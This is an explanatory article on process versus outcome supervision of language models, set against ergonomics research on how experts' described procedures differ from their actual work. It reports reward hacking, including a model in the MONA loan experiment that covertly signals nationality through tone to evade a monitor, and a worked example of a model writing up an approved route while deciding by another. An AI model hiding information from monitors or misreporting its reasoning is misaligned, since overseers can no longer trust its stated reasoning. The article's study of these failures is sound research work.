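# Process supervision and the gap between how experts describe their work and how they do it

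## What process supervision rewards, and how written, reported and actual procedures differ

Process supervision trains an AI model by giving it feedback on each step of its work. Outcome supervision, a simpler method, gives feedback only on the final result. Developers use both on large language models. These models can write out their reasoning before or with an answer, called a chain of thought, which provides steps to score.

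Process supervision requires someone to decide what counts as a good step. In school mathematics, the standard is logic. In medicine, law or aircraft maintenance, it usually comes from a guideline, a manual or an expert's description of the job. Researchers who watch people work have reported since the 1950s that skilled workers often do something different. A model that is rewarded for the described method might therefore fail to learn what the experts know, or might learn to recite the method while doing something else. It might also outperform the experts if their habits are worse than their manuals.

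### Scoring the answer and scoring the steps

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a scoring system gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. If the scoring leaves out something the designers care about, nothing else in the procedure supplies it, and the model may find ways to score well that the designers would reject if they understood them. Researchers call this reward hacking.

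Suppose a jacket costs £80, the shop takes a quarter off, and the customer also has a £10 voucher, so the right price is £50. A model writes that a quarter of 80 is 30, that 80 minus 30 is 50, and that the customer pays £50. It got the quarter wrong and forgot the voucher, and the two mistakes cancelled out. Outcome supervision gives this attempt full marks. Process supervision marks down the first step for the wrong quarter and the last step for leaving out the voucher. In a second attempt, the model writes that a quarter of 80 is 20, that 80 minus 20 is 60, and that 60 minus 10 is 40. Outcome supervision gives this attempt no marks, although only the last subtraction is wrong. Process supervision credits the first two steps and penalises the third.

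People cannot read every step of millions of attempts, so developers usually train a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of another model's work. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that these scorers learn from imperfect labels and that a model in training can exploit their quirks, so a high step score does not guarantee a sound step.

Developers accept the extra trouble partly for performance, because feedback on steps shows where an attempt went wrong. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that in mathematics, a scorer trained on feedback about steps picked out right answers more often than one trained on final answers alone. OpenAI also gave a safety reason: the method trains the model to produce reasoning that people endorse. AI safety researchers call the performance lost by using a safer method an "alignment tax". OpenAI described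 the tax here as negative, meaning that the safer method performed better, but said it was unknown whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

### From approved steps to safety

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, writing in 2022 for Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, made the safety case for process supervision at length. They observe that people can trust a system without having seen it succeed. Engineers had no similar telescopes to go by, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan. People could trust an AI system in the same way if they broke a long task into pieces they understood and supervised each piece.

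Process supervision would help with tasks such as thirty-year forecasts and policy decisions, where results arrive too late to train on. Because people would judge each part of the system on how well it fills its own role, the system would also not be trained to raise a measure of results. Any such measure is a stand-in for what people want, and a capable enough system trained on it will eventually raise it by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions, if that is easier than doing the job.

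Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that training on results can almost always beat process supervision on any single metric, and that in vision and language it had already displaced more structured systems. They also gave a sample procedure, which they called "far from a great process", for working out from published studies whether to take iron supplements. The steps were to clarify the question, search for studies, discard the irrelevant and weak ones, and summarise the rest.

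In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described training a system to produce plans that look good to people. The reward depends on their judgement of the plan, not on how well it works. Such a system can cheat only by fooling whoever reads the plan, which leaves much less to guard than if the reward depended on everything that might happen in the world afterwards.

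The difference between the two proposals is easy to miss. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says he saw it only after a 7,000-word exchange of comments with Karnofsky. He had assumed that the safety came from limiting the hidden computation between steps, which may be true of Stuhlmüller and Byun's proposal. In Karnofsky's version, an AI may think for five hours in a way nobody can follow and then propose sending an email, but it must have no contact with the outside world while it thinks. An auditor judges some of the proposals before anyone carries them out, and the feedback changes only the thinking since the previous proposal. Training then never rewards an action for its results in the world, so it cannot accidentally reinforce manipulation that worked and went unnoticed.

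This idea now also goes by the name MONA, for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, worked it out as a training method at Google DeepMind. At each step the two kinds of training push the model to maximise different sums:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected rewards from all later steps
- MONA: reward now + an overseer's approval now

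The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. It takes the place of what later happens.

One of their experiments shows why scoring the steps does not give this protection by itself. A language model handled invented loan applications in two steps. It rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described an English applicant more doubtfully than a Welsh one with identical finances, and its score rose above the maximum possible without knowing the nationality. The MONA model received the same step rewards,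 but its score stayed at that maximum.

The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers reversed the monitor's sign by mistake, so it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary model still hid it. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before the training began.

"Process supervision" covers two different interventions. Step scoring, as in OpenAI's mathematics work, scores each line of a written argument, and developers can combine it with training on final results. MONA scores a proposed action, can do so without using the reasoning behind it, and excludes the action's results from the training reward.

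The drawback of MONA's design is that an overseer will not approve a good move that makes no sense to them. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later saw that it was brilliant. A MONA system would struggle to learn such a move. In January 2025, the researchers did not recommend the method for the AI systems of that time.

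Byrnes thinks process supervision could demand too much of the overseer to be workable. For example, an AI designing an aircraft might propose asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper steel. To steer the training, the overseer must not only find this reasonable but also recognize it, among a thousand or a million similar proposals, as the one that moves the project forward. That requires much of the knowledge the AI has built up along the way. The training therefore depends heavily on the overseer's idea of good work, which often comes from documents and from what experts say.

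### Three versions of the same job

A written procedure is the set of steps in a manual, guideline or textbook. A reported procedure is what experts say when someone asks how they do the work. Actual practice is what an observer sees them do.

Firefighting shows how far these can part. One fire department's rules forbade crews to approach a fire from opposite sides, since one crew can push the fire into the other. Naikar and Elix (2016), in *Integrated System Design*, retell a field study by Bigley and Roberts in which a firefighter described using opposing hoses as the main tactic. The department regarded such departures as legitimate if they served its goals and were unlikely to harm anyone. (Strictly, the hose story is itself a reported procedure, since it comes from a firefighter's account.)

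The distinction between prescribed and real work has its roots in French-speaking ergonomics. Daniellou (2005), in *The French-speaking ergonomists' approach to work activity*, traces the field's foundations to *L'analyse du travail*, a 1955 book by the neuropsychologist André Ombredane and the statistician Jean-Marie Faverge. The two worked at a centre that selected adults for training courses, and they found that the aptitude tests did not correspond to real work tasks. Ombredane told analysts to look at "the What and the How", meaning what the task requires and how the people under observation really meet those requirements. French writers long treated prescribed and real work as opposites. Daniellou notes that they developed the idea of prescription as one component of real work only much later. For example, a mechanic has to deal with the manual as well as the engine.

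*Analysis of Activities, Tasks and Work Systems* (2011), an article in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia, gives several reasons for the gap. Workers' strategies vary from person to person and from day to day, conditions fluctuate, chance events require responses outside the plan, and planners do not always know the conditions in which people will carry out the plan.

Safety researchers distinguish work-as-imagined from work-as-done. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can we ever imagine how work is done?*, defines work-as-imagined as the explicit or implicit assumptions people have about how work should be done. Work-as-done is how someone actually does it, on one occasion or routinely. Work-as-imagined therefore includes a manager's unspoken expectations and a worker's own plan for the day, as well as written procedures. Hollnagel argues that nobody can prescribe work exactly, even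 in principle, because every prescription assumes certain conditions and conditions keep changing. Chip and drug factories come close to exact prescription by keeping conditions stable, at considerable cost.

Reported procedure should be a separate category because researchers easily mistake it for actual practice. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams, in *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, tie work-as-done to the direct experience of the people who do the work, and the obvious way to learn about someone's experience is to ask them. *Using FRAM visualisations in quality improvement projects* (2025), a study of blood-thinning drugs around surgery, aimed to describe work-as-done at two hospitals, but it relied on interviews with eight professionals in each and so collected reported procedure.

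According to Shorrock's *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed* (2020), such accounts differ from the work itself because speakers may not know enough, may find the technical details hard to convey, or may fear the consequences of being candid. The ILO Encyclopaedia adds unreliable memory and people's habit of tidying up their reasoning afterwards. The accounts also leave out some tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. General practitioners' "mindlines", the mostly unspoken guidelines they share, are partly tacit.

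None of the written, reported and actual procedures is necessarily the best way to do the job. Hollnagel recounts that early work study, known as Taylorism or scientific management, treated the planners' version as right and the workers' version as less effective. People can just as easily romanticise the workers' version. Naikar and Elix distinguish between how people should ideally do the work, how they do it, and how they could do it effectively.

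In a study of power-station start-ups by De Keyser and Housiaux (1989), summarised in the ILO Encyclopaedia, engineers and operators achieved very similar results. But interviews and questionnaires showed that they knew very different things, and the operators were sometimes wrong about how the plant's variables affected one another. The operators also monitored more variables and checked them more often. A trainer who rewarded correct theory would have penalised operators who did the job as well as the engineers, while rewarding the operators' own explanations would have taught their errors and perhaps missed their more frequent checking.

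### The argument that rewarding steps loses skill

The worry about process supervision combines several claims that can fail separately:

1. The steps that earn reward come from written or reported procedures.
2. Those procedures differ from what skilled people actually do.
3. The difference carries skill, so that experts do better because of it.
4. Training that pays for the described steps therefore loses the skill, or teaches the model to display the steps while it works in some other way.

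The first claim holds less widely than it once did, because many step rewards are now built automatically, without a manual. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) lists many methods for doing this. Some use rollouts, in which the model finishes the problem many times from a given step and a program counts how often the answer is correct. Others rely on automated verification or on the model's own uncertainty.

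But some training does use documents directly. In deliberative alignment, the model learns to reason through the text of human-written safety specifications before it responds. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) treats this method as an extension of process supervision. Human labelling can also narrow what earns reward, even when nobody consults a document. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes the risk of a "human ceiling", where the scorer penalises valid reasoning because it was beyond the abilities of the people who labelled the steps.

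Rollouts can get past that limit, but they are somewhat less safe. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues computed the approval by letting a frozen model finish the task and grading its decision. The model in training again used its tone to covertly convey nationality. A step reward that draws on results can reinforce skills that no manual records, but the same mechanism can also reinforce gaming.

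Decades of ergonomics research support the second claim, though the size of the gap varies between trades. The third is much shakier as a generalisation. A departure from the manual may reflect expertise, a shortcut taken under time pressure, or a habit that the manual rightly forbids. Hollnagel says only that the difference "may or may not be problematic". Deciding whether it is requires evidence about results in each trade. The fourth claim depends on how much weight the reward gives to the steps and on what the scorer can see, and simple arithmetic helps in assessing it.

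### A worked example

Suppose a model can reach a decision by a documented route that succeeds 70% of the time, or by an undocumented one that succeeds 85% of the time. It earns 1 point for a correct answer and a bonus of λ points for following the document:

reward = correct + λ × (followed the document)

The average reward is 0.70 + λ for the documented route and 0.85 for the undocumented route. Once the bonus λ exceeds 0.15, training favours the documented route, and accuracy falls by 15 percentage points while the average reward goes up. If the developers give the bonus only when the answer is also correct, the average reward for the documented route becomes 0.70 × (1 + λ). This helps slightly by raising the threshold to 0.85 ÷ 0.70 − 1, or about 0.21.

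A smaller bonus can still do harm early in training. A model that is not yet good at the undocumented route gets a reliable reward for following the documented one. If it seldom tries the undocumented route, it has little chance to learn that this route is better.

The bonus can do less harm than the average success rates suggest. Suppose both routes succeed 90% of the time on routine cases, which make up three-quarters of the total. On the remaining quarter, the documented route succeeds 10% of the time and the undocumented one 70%. The overall rates are still 70% and 85%. A model that can tell the two kinds of case apart will follow the document on routine cases, where doing so doesn't lower accuracy, and depart from it on the others unless λ exceeds 0.60. A bonus of 0.2 would therefore not reduce the model's accuracy. The bonus is most dangerous for a model that cannot recognise when the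 document has stopped applying.

All of this assumes that the score reflects the route the model actually took, but it is usually based only on the text. A model that decides by the undocumented route and writes up the documented one gets a reward of 0.85 + λ, which is higher than the reward for either honest option whenever λ is above zero. Its decisions remain accurate, but people can no longer use the written reasoning to learn how the model decided, which was the safety benefit they wanted from it.

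*Debate-to-Skill* (2026), a system for judging which AI agents suit a user's query, uses a reward of this form. It gives 1.0 for the correct verdict, another 0.1 if the reasoning contains all the required sections, and another 0.1 if the skills it selects are valid ones that the system retrieved. A better route that earned neither bonus would miss out on 0.2, enough to lose in the example above, where the threshold is 0.15. A model can probably fill in the required sections however it reached its verdict, so this kind of bonus affects how the model presents its reasoning more than how it reaches the verdict. The verifier does not check whether the reasoning follows; the developers leave that to separate training on complete example traces and to an audit.

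## Mathematics: rewarding valid steps compared with rewarding right answers

Researchers first compared process and outcome supervision of language models in detail on mathematics problems, where a program can check most answers and a careful reader can check each step without consulting a manual.

### School word problems

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind measured two kinds of error on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model got wrong. Reasoning error, which they call trace error, is the share of correctly answered problems where the written solution contains a wrong step.

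One of their problems shows why they needed both. Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice on each trip, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. A model trained only on whether its answers were right calculated that he uses six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and correctly answered 12.

To get step labels, the researchers showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake, meaning either a false statement or a step the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. The researchers counted every step before the mistake as correct and every step from the mistake onward as incorrect. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed a test that required them to find the mistake in three solutions out of four, and the researchers later threw out the work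 of four of those 21. The final dataset had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

One form of process supervision trained the model to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K, and the other used the step labels to train a process reward model. For comparison, an outcome-supervised model was given five worked examples and then trained on whichever of its own attempts reached the right answer.

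At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem. Without a scorer, the system chose the most common answer. With a scorer, it weighted each solution by the scorer's estimate that the solution was correct, then chose the answer with the highest total. For example, three solutions with the answer 12, each scored at 0.2, would lose to a single solution with the answer 14 scored at 0.9. The system then presented the highest-scoring solution that gave the chosen answer.

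| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Scorer trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Scorer trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Scorer trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

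Supervising the steps hardly changed how often the model got the answer right, but the model reached far fewer right answers through bad reasoning. The reasoning figures are rough because they come from 200 problems per model and annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both annotators had to agree on a mistake, and 31.7% if one was enough.

The scorer trained on answers, without step labels, was surprisingly good at judging individual steps. Its judgments matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer. When they trained the outcome-supervised model against this scorer instead of directly against the answers, the model's reasoning error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

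They warn against expecting the same in other fields. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers indirectly rewards valid steps. Elsewhere, bad conduct can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

### Competition problems

OpenAI's claim that feedback on steps produces a better scorer rests on a larger study by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They used MATH, a much harder set of problems. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions one step to a line, and human labellers gave each step one of three marks:

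- positive: correct, reasonable and a move towards the solution
- neutral: correct and reasonable, but no progress
- negative: incorrect or unreasonable

Labellers stopped at the first step they marked negative in each solution. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. Most of the solutions they saw had a wrong final answer but a high rating from the current scorer, so the scorer had missed at least one mistake in each. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

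The scorer estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied the probabilities together. Four steps at 95% give a solution 0.81, while three steps at 99% and one at 30% give it 0.29. Neutral steps counted as correct, so a valid but pointless step cost almost nothing. (Multiplying does slightly favour short solutions: ten steps at 95% come to only 0.60.)

Lightman and colleagues compared three ways of picking one of GPT-4's 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. They report that using a process-supervised scorer gave the right answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome-supervised scorer and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%, in the same order.

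The two scorers had learned from different sets of solutions, so the kind of label may not have been the only cause of the difference between them. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with small models, using their large process-supervised scorer in place of human labellers. The small scorers all trained on the same solutions and differed only in the kind of label. Those trained on step labels still did better at every size of dataset. Their advantage grew with the amount of data, which Lightman and colleagues think explains why Uesato's team, with far fewer labels, saw little difference in final answers.

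The researchers did not train GPT-4 against the scorer. The 78.2% measures how well the scorer picks among finished solutions, not what a model would learn if the scorer supplied its reward. Picking from a larger pool does put some pressure on the scorer, because the pool will contain more wrong solutions that it mistakenly rates highly. On the easiest problems, the outcome-supervised scorer did slightly worse as the pool grew, but the process-supervised one did not.

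### Why the gap between proof and discovery does little harm

Both teams had labellers judge whether a language model's steps were valid, not whether a mathematician would have solved the problem that way. Lightman's team gave labellers the final answer but withheld the reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one approach.

Uesato's team first asked annotators to write a corrected version of the mistaken step, which was closer to rewarding a described procedure, but they later dropped this method. Some corrections stuck too close to the reference solution, even when the model was partway through a different, valid approach. People who have to supply a step tend to write the textbook's next line, even though they can accept a line they would never have written when they only have to check it.

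Published proofs in mathematics also differ from the work that produced them. A mathematician might work out a few small cases, guess a formula, try two proofs that fail and then prove the formula by induction. The published proof would contain only the formula and the induction. Rewarding a model for resembling published proofs could discourage it from working out small cases and guessing, even though the mathematician found the formula that way.

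A reward for validity doesn't have this problem. Whether a step follows from the previous ones doesn't depend on how it was found, so the scorer can leave the search to the model and judge only the steps it produces. Lightman's team gives the example of simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which takes several trigonometric identities in an order that is far from obvious. GPT-4 found a valid solution in about one attempt in a thousand, and the scorer recognised it. Process rewards are harder to apply in medicine, because a doctor can follow every step of a guideline and still choose the wrong treatment.

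However, the labels were not quite neutral about method. Labellers could mark a true step negative if it seemed unreasonable, and under Uesato's rule a dead end is a major mistake because the model has to undo it. How much a model is penalised for trying out ideas in its written solution depends on how it words them. In one solution printed by Lightman's team, GPT-4 tries 3, notes that it fails, tries 5 and finds that it works. The scorer accepted this because every line is true. A model that makes a false statement and corrects it several lines later would lose marks at the false line, even though catching one's own mistakes is a valuable habit.

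### DeepSeek-R1: rewarding answers alone

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model without judging or rewarding the content of its reasoning steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model earned a reward for a correct answer, or for code that passed its tests, and another for placing its reasoning and answer between the right markers.

For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and the training algorithm compared each with the rest of the group:

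advantage = (reward for this attempt − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward without the formatting reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every step in an attempt gets the same number, so a mistake in a solution that still reaches the right answer is reinforced as much as the good steps around it. Training relies on many thousands of attempts to average this out.

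During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's reasoning also grew longer, it checked its work and tried alternatives more often, and at one point its use of the word "wait" jumped. DeepSeek did not directly reward any of these habits.

Rewarding right answers can produce strong mathematical reasoning without any step labels. The method needs questions whose answers a program can check, and DeepSeek left proofs out of the training because their correctness is hard to determine. It also needs a capable starting model, since DeepSeek's early attempts with smaller models produced no meaningful gains on AIME. R1-Zero's base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. To check how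 much this exposure mattered, DeepSeek repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which predates OpenAI's first reasoning model. After this training, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-following version.

DeepSeek had tried process reward models and given them up, for three reasons:

1. In general reasoning it is hard to say what counts as one step.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
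3. A model in training learns to exploit the scorer, and retraining the scorer takes extra computing power and complicates the work.

DeepSeek gives no measurements for this failed attempt and says the failure does not prove the method unworkable. It also acknowledges that process reward models are good at picking the best of several finished solutions, which is how Lightman's team used theirs, so the two results are compatible. A scorer that is reliable at first can become unreliable once a model has trained against it for thousands of steps and learned what kinds of solutions get higher scores than they deserve. This objection applies to learned scorers in general. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek also graded final answers with fixed rules instead of a learned scorer.

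The company's best-known argument is a conjecture, which it calls a "hypothesis", that human-defined reasoning patterns may limit a model's exploration. For this reason, it skipped the usual first stage of training on human-written solutions. It argues that these solutions often leave out reflection and checking, so a model that imitates them learns the tidied version of the work. This is the gap between proof and discovery again, and it could do harm here because the model copies the written solution instead of having its own steps checked. However, the conjecture is about demonstrations, and it does not follow that validity labels would limit a model in the same way.

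The later stages of the project offer some evidence about the effect of human patterns, but they differed in too many ways to isolate it. R1-Zero's reasoning was difficult to follow and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built a second model, R1. It had people and another model rewrite some of R1-Zero's solutions in a more natural style, then began R1's training with a few thousand such examples. After this stage, R1 scored 59.0% on AIME, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%, and 58.0% on a Chinese olympiad, compared with 88.1%. This looks like the harm that DeepSeek had predicted, but DeepSeek attributed the lower scores to the small size of the dataset. Further training took R1 to 79.8% on AIME, slightly above R1-Zero, but only to 78.8% on the olympiad.

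DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the model's reasoning that were in the intended language. In a comparison with and without it, this reward for the form of the reasoning slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable reasoning.

### When answers are enough in theory

R1-Zero may have succeeded by brute force, learning more slowly from answers than it would have from step labels. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, outcome supervision, where a learner sees only the result, is statistically no harder than process supervision, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps.

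In their setting, each step has a true reward and the outcome is the sum:

outcome = reward for step 1 + reward for step 2 + … + reward for step H

Process supervision gives the learner a reward for each step, while outcome supervision gives only the total. With enough totals, the learner can look for step rewards that add up to them, then train on these estimates as if they were labels.

Errors on individual steps can cancel. The learner might overrate one step by 0.3 and underrate another by 0.3, match the total exactly, and be badly wrong about a new model that takes the first step without the second. The proof shows that such errors have little effect if many attempts pass through the same situations, because the attempts then combine different beginnings with different endings. If the learner's errors on the beginnings varied much, the errors in the totals would vary too, and its estimates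 would no longer fit the data.

The guarantee limits how far the learner's estimate of a new model's performance can be from the truth. Leaving out a constant and a term for the range of reward functions the learner considers, the limit is:

error ≤ √(H³ × C ÷ number of attempts in the data)

C measures how well the data covers what the new model would do. Every choice available in every situation has a ratio, which is how often the new model would make that choice in that situation divided by how often it occurs in the data. C is the largest of these ratios. If the new model does something the data never contains, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

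Jia and colleagues proved that covering individual steps is enough for outcome supervision. Researchers had expected it to require coverage of whole routes, which is far more demanding. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, the data comes from choosing at random, and the new model always takes the first option. Half the data takes the first option at any given step, so C is 2. Only one attempt in 1,024 takes it at all ten steps, so the equivalent ratio for whole routes is 1,024.

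This advantage disappears in the usual way of training language models, where the "situation" is everything written so far. Two different beginnings then never lead to the same situation. Being in the right situation at the tenth step means having made the right choice at all nine earlier steps, and C is 1,024 again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss training on people's preferences between pairs of responses. The theorem still holds for such models, but its guarantee becomes very weak. It is more useful in fields such as robotics, where a machine can reach the same position in many ways. H³ can matter too, since it is 1,000 for ten steps, though Jia and colleagues think later work might reduce it.

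The assumption that rewards add up also fits validity poorly, because a solution can reach the right answer through flawed steps, as the first attempt at the jacket problem did. The theorem treats a step's reward as its contribution to the result, so it supports the view that developers can get right answers without step labels. It does not give a reason to dismiss the extra reasoning errors that Uesato's team found in models trained on answers.

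### Step scores without annotators

Much of the work since 2023 has tried to score individual steps using only the correctness of the final answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) traces several versions of this method. Math-Shepherd uses rollouts, in which a model finishes the problem from each step. OmegaPRM adds a tree search, an approach that *MM-PRM* (2025) describes as the most effective for multi-step mathematics. RL Tango uses only outcome rewards to train a verifier that writes out its judgements.

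*AutoPSV* (2024) instead uses the kind of scorer that had surprised Uesato's team, a verifier trained on final answers alone. After each step, the method records the verifier's confidence that the solution will succeed. If confidence falls by more than a set amount, the method labels that step as the first error.

These scores measure how promising a step is, which is not quite the same as whether it is valid. A false step can score well if the model usually recovers from it. The model may also be unable to follow up a brilliant step, which can then score badly.

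How developers use the scores matters as well. Suppose a model starts a problem with a 50% chance of success and can take either of two routes:

| | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Sum of chances | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 90% | 90% | 70% | 2.5 | +0.2 |
| Route B | 30% | 60% | 100% | 1.9 | +0.5 |

Rewarding the model for its chance of success after each step favours route A, which looks good throughout but ends worse. Rewarding the change in that chance favours route B, because the rises and falls cancel and only the end result affects the total. Jia and colleagues proved more generally that rewarding the change leads to the best policy whichever model completes the solution, provided the estimates are accurate, while rewarding the chance itself can lead to a worse one. This is encouraging for methods that learn from a weak model's continuations.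 Route B's first step lowers that model's estimated chance of success, but the total reward still favours route B.

Outcome-based scores are partly a response to the "human ceiling" on labelled steps. Uesato's team made an early version of that argument, using computer chips as an example. Engineers can reward a chip's layout for its size and power consumption, but they would need detailed expertise in layout to reward the steps of designing it. The team wrote that people will need to understand more where process supervision has to compete with outcome supervision, perhaps with help from AI.

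People can usually check much more mathematics than they would write themselves, so a model that learns from validity labels is less limited than one that imitates human solutions. But it is still limited by what people can check, even on easy material. When Uesato's annotators judged whether school-level solutions with right answers were sound throughout, pairs of them agreed 87% of the time. Most solutions were sound, however, so they would often have agreed by chance. On a scale that corrects for this, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.34.

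Trained scorers have these limits and others of their own. In one problem from Lightman's study, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. GPT-4 counted five favourable outcomes, one for each colour, and the scorer accepted this count. There are ten, because Bob has two balls of the colour Alice moved and can return either. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues (2024) that existing process reward models typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step.

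The cost of human labels also rises quickly outside mathematics. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that checks regulatory compliance in 12 steps of legal reasoning. Outcome supervision needs one label for the verdict, while process supervision needs an expert or a trained scorer to label all 12 steps.

Proofs have no final number to compare with an answer key, so outcome-based scores help little in judging them. *LeanPRM* gets its step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier for proofs written in ordinary language. Lean accepts any step that follows from the ones before it, including steps that no annotator would have thought of or been able to check.

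## Surgeons and magistrates: what experts leave out when they describe their work

Surgery and criminal justice have nothing like the proof checker Lean, so a developer who wants to score a model's steps in these fields will probably ask experts what the right steps are and turn their answers into a rubric, a list of scoring criteria. But experts may misdescribe what they do even when they answer honestly.

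### Whether people can report their own thinking

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People can fail to notice something that influenced them, or notice it without realising that it did. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour much as an outsider would, by choosing a plausible cause. These explanations are sincere, and they are correct when the plausible cause is the real one.

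*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) analysed people's explanations of choices they had never made. Participants picked the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter sometimes swapped the photographs by sleight of hand and asked them to explain why they had picked the face they were now holding. Many did not notice the swap and gave reasons anyway. The researchers found very few differences between the wording of these reasons and the wording of reasons for real choices.

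Anders Ericsson, a psychologist who studied expertise, and Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people report reliably on what they are already attending to, but not on processes they never attended to and have to infer. Someone multiplying 24 by 6 aloud might say "four sixes are 24, carry the two", because those numbers are in their mind. If someone later asks why they began with the units, they may have to make up a reason. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998), Ericsson and Simon therefore distinguished thinking aloud from describing or explaining one's thinking. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) supports the preference for reports made during the task, since people who spoke while making decisions said more, and revealed more of the intermediate steps, than people who reported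 afterwards.

The two sides agree that people cannot directly report a step they never attend to, which matters for skilled manual work. Wilson and Dunn, in *Self-Knowledge*, list perception and motor learning among the processes that people cannot consciously access, and surgeons rely heavily on both.

### What surgeons leave out

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons as each taught a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. They told the surgeons to think out loud and describe the steps and decisions as thoroughly as possible. Afterwards, each surgeon described the procedure again from memory and could add anything they had missed.

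The researchers then used cognitive task analysis, a set of methods for drawing out the decisions behind skilled work. An investigator reviewed the films and asked each surgeon what they had been deciding and which parts were difficult. She used the answers to list 26 essential steps. A second list contained decisions, such as whether the bowel is clean enough and how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. The researchers compared both lists with what each surgeon had said while teaching.

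| | Steps mentioned | Steps with an explanation of how to do them | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The last column is approximate because the paper gives the number of decisions as 14 in some places and 16 in others. All three surgeons were known in their department as outstanding teachers.

Sullivan and colleagues think that practice makes a skill automatic, so that experts have "literally lost access" to parts of what they do. But in the study's interviews, the same surgeons supplied the missing steps when asked the right questions, which suggests that the loss is less complete. The surgeons may also have left out some steps on the list, such as obtaining the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works, because they seemed too obvious to mention. The list came from the three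 surgeons under study, so if all of them overlooked a step even under questioning, it is not on the list and the true omission rates are higher.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) brought in other experts to help build the list. Three surgeons taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening through the front of the neck into the airway. The researchers then recruited three more surgeons for cognitive task analysis and drew up a standard list of 46 items. On average, the teaching surgeons left out:

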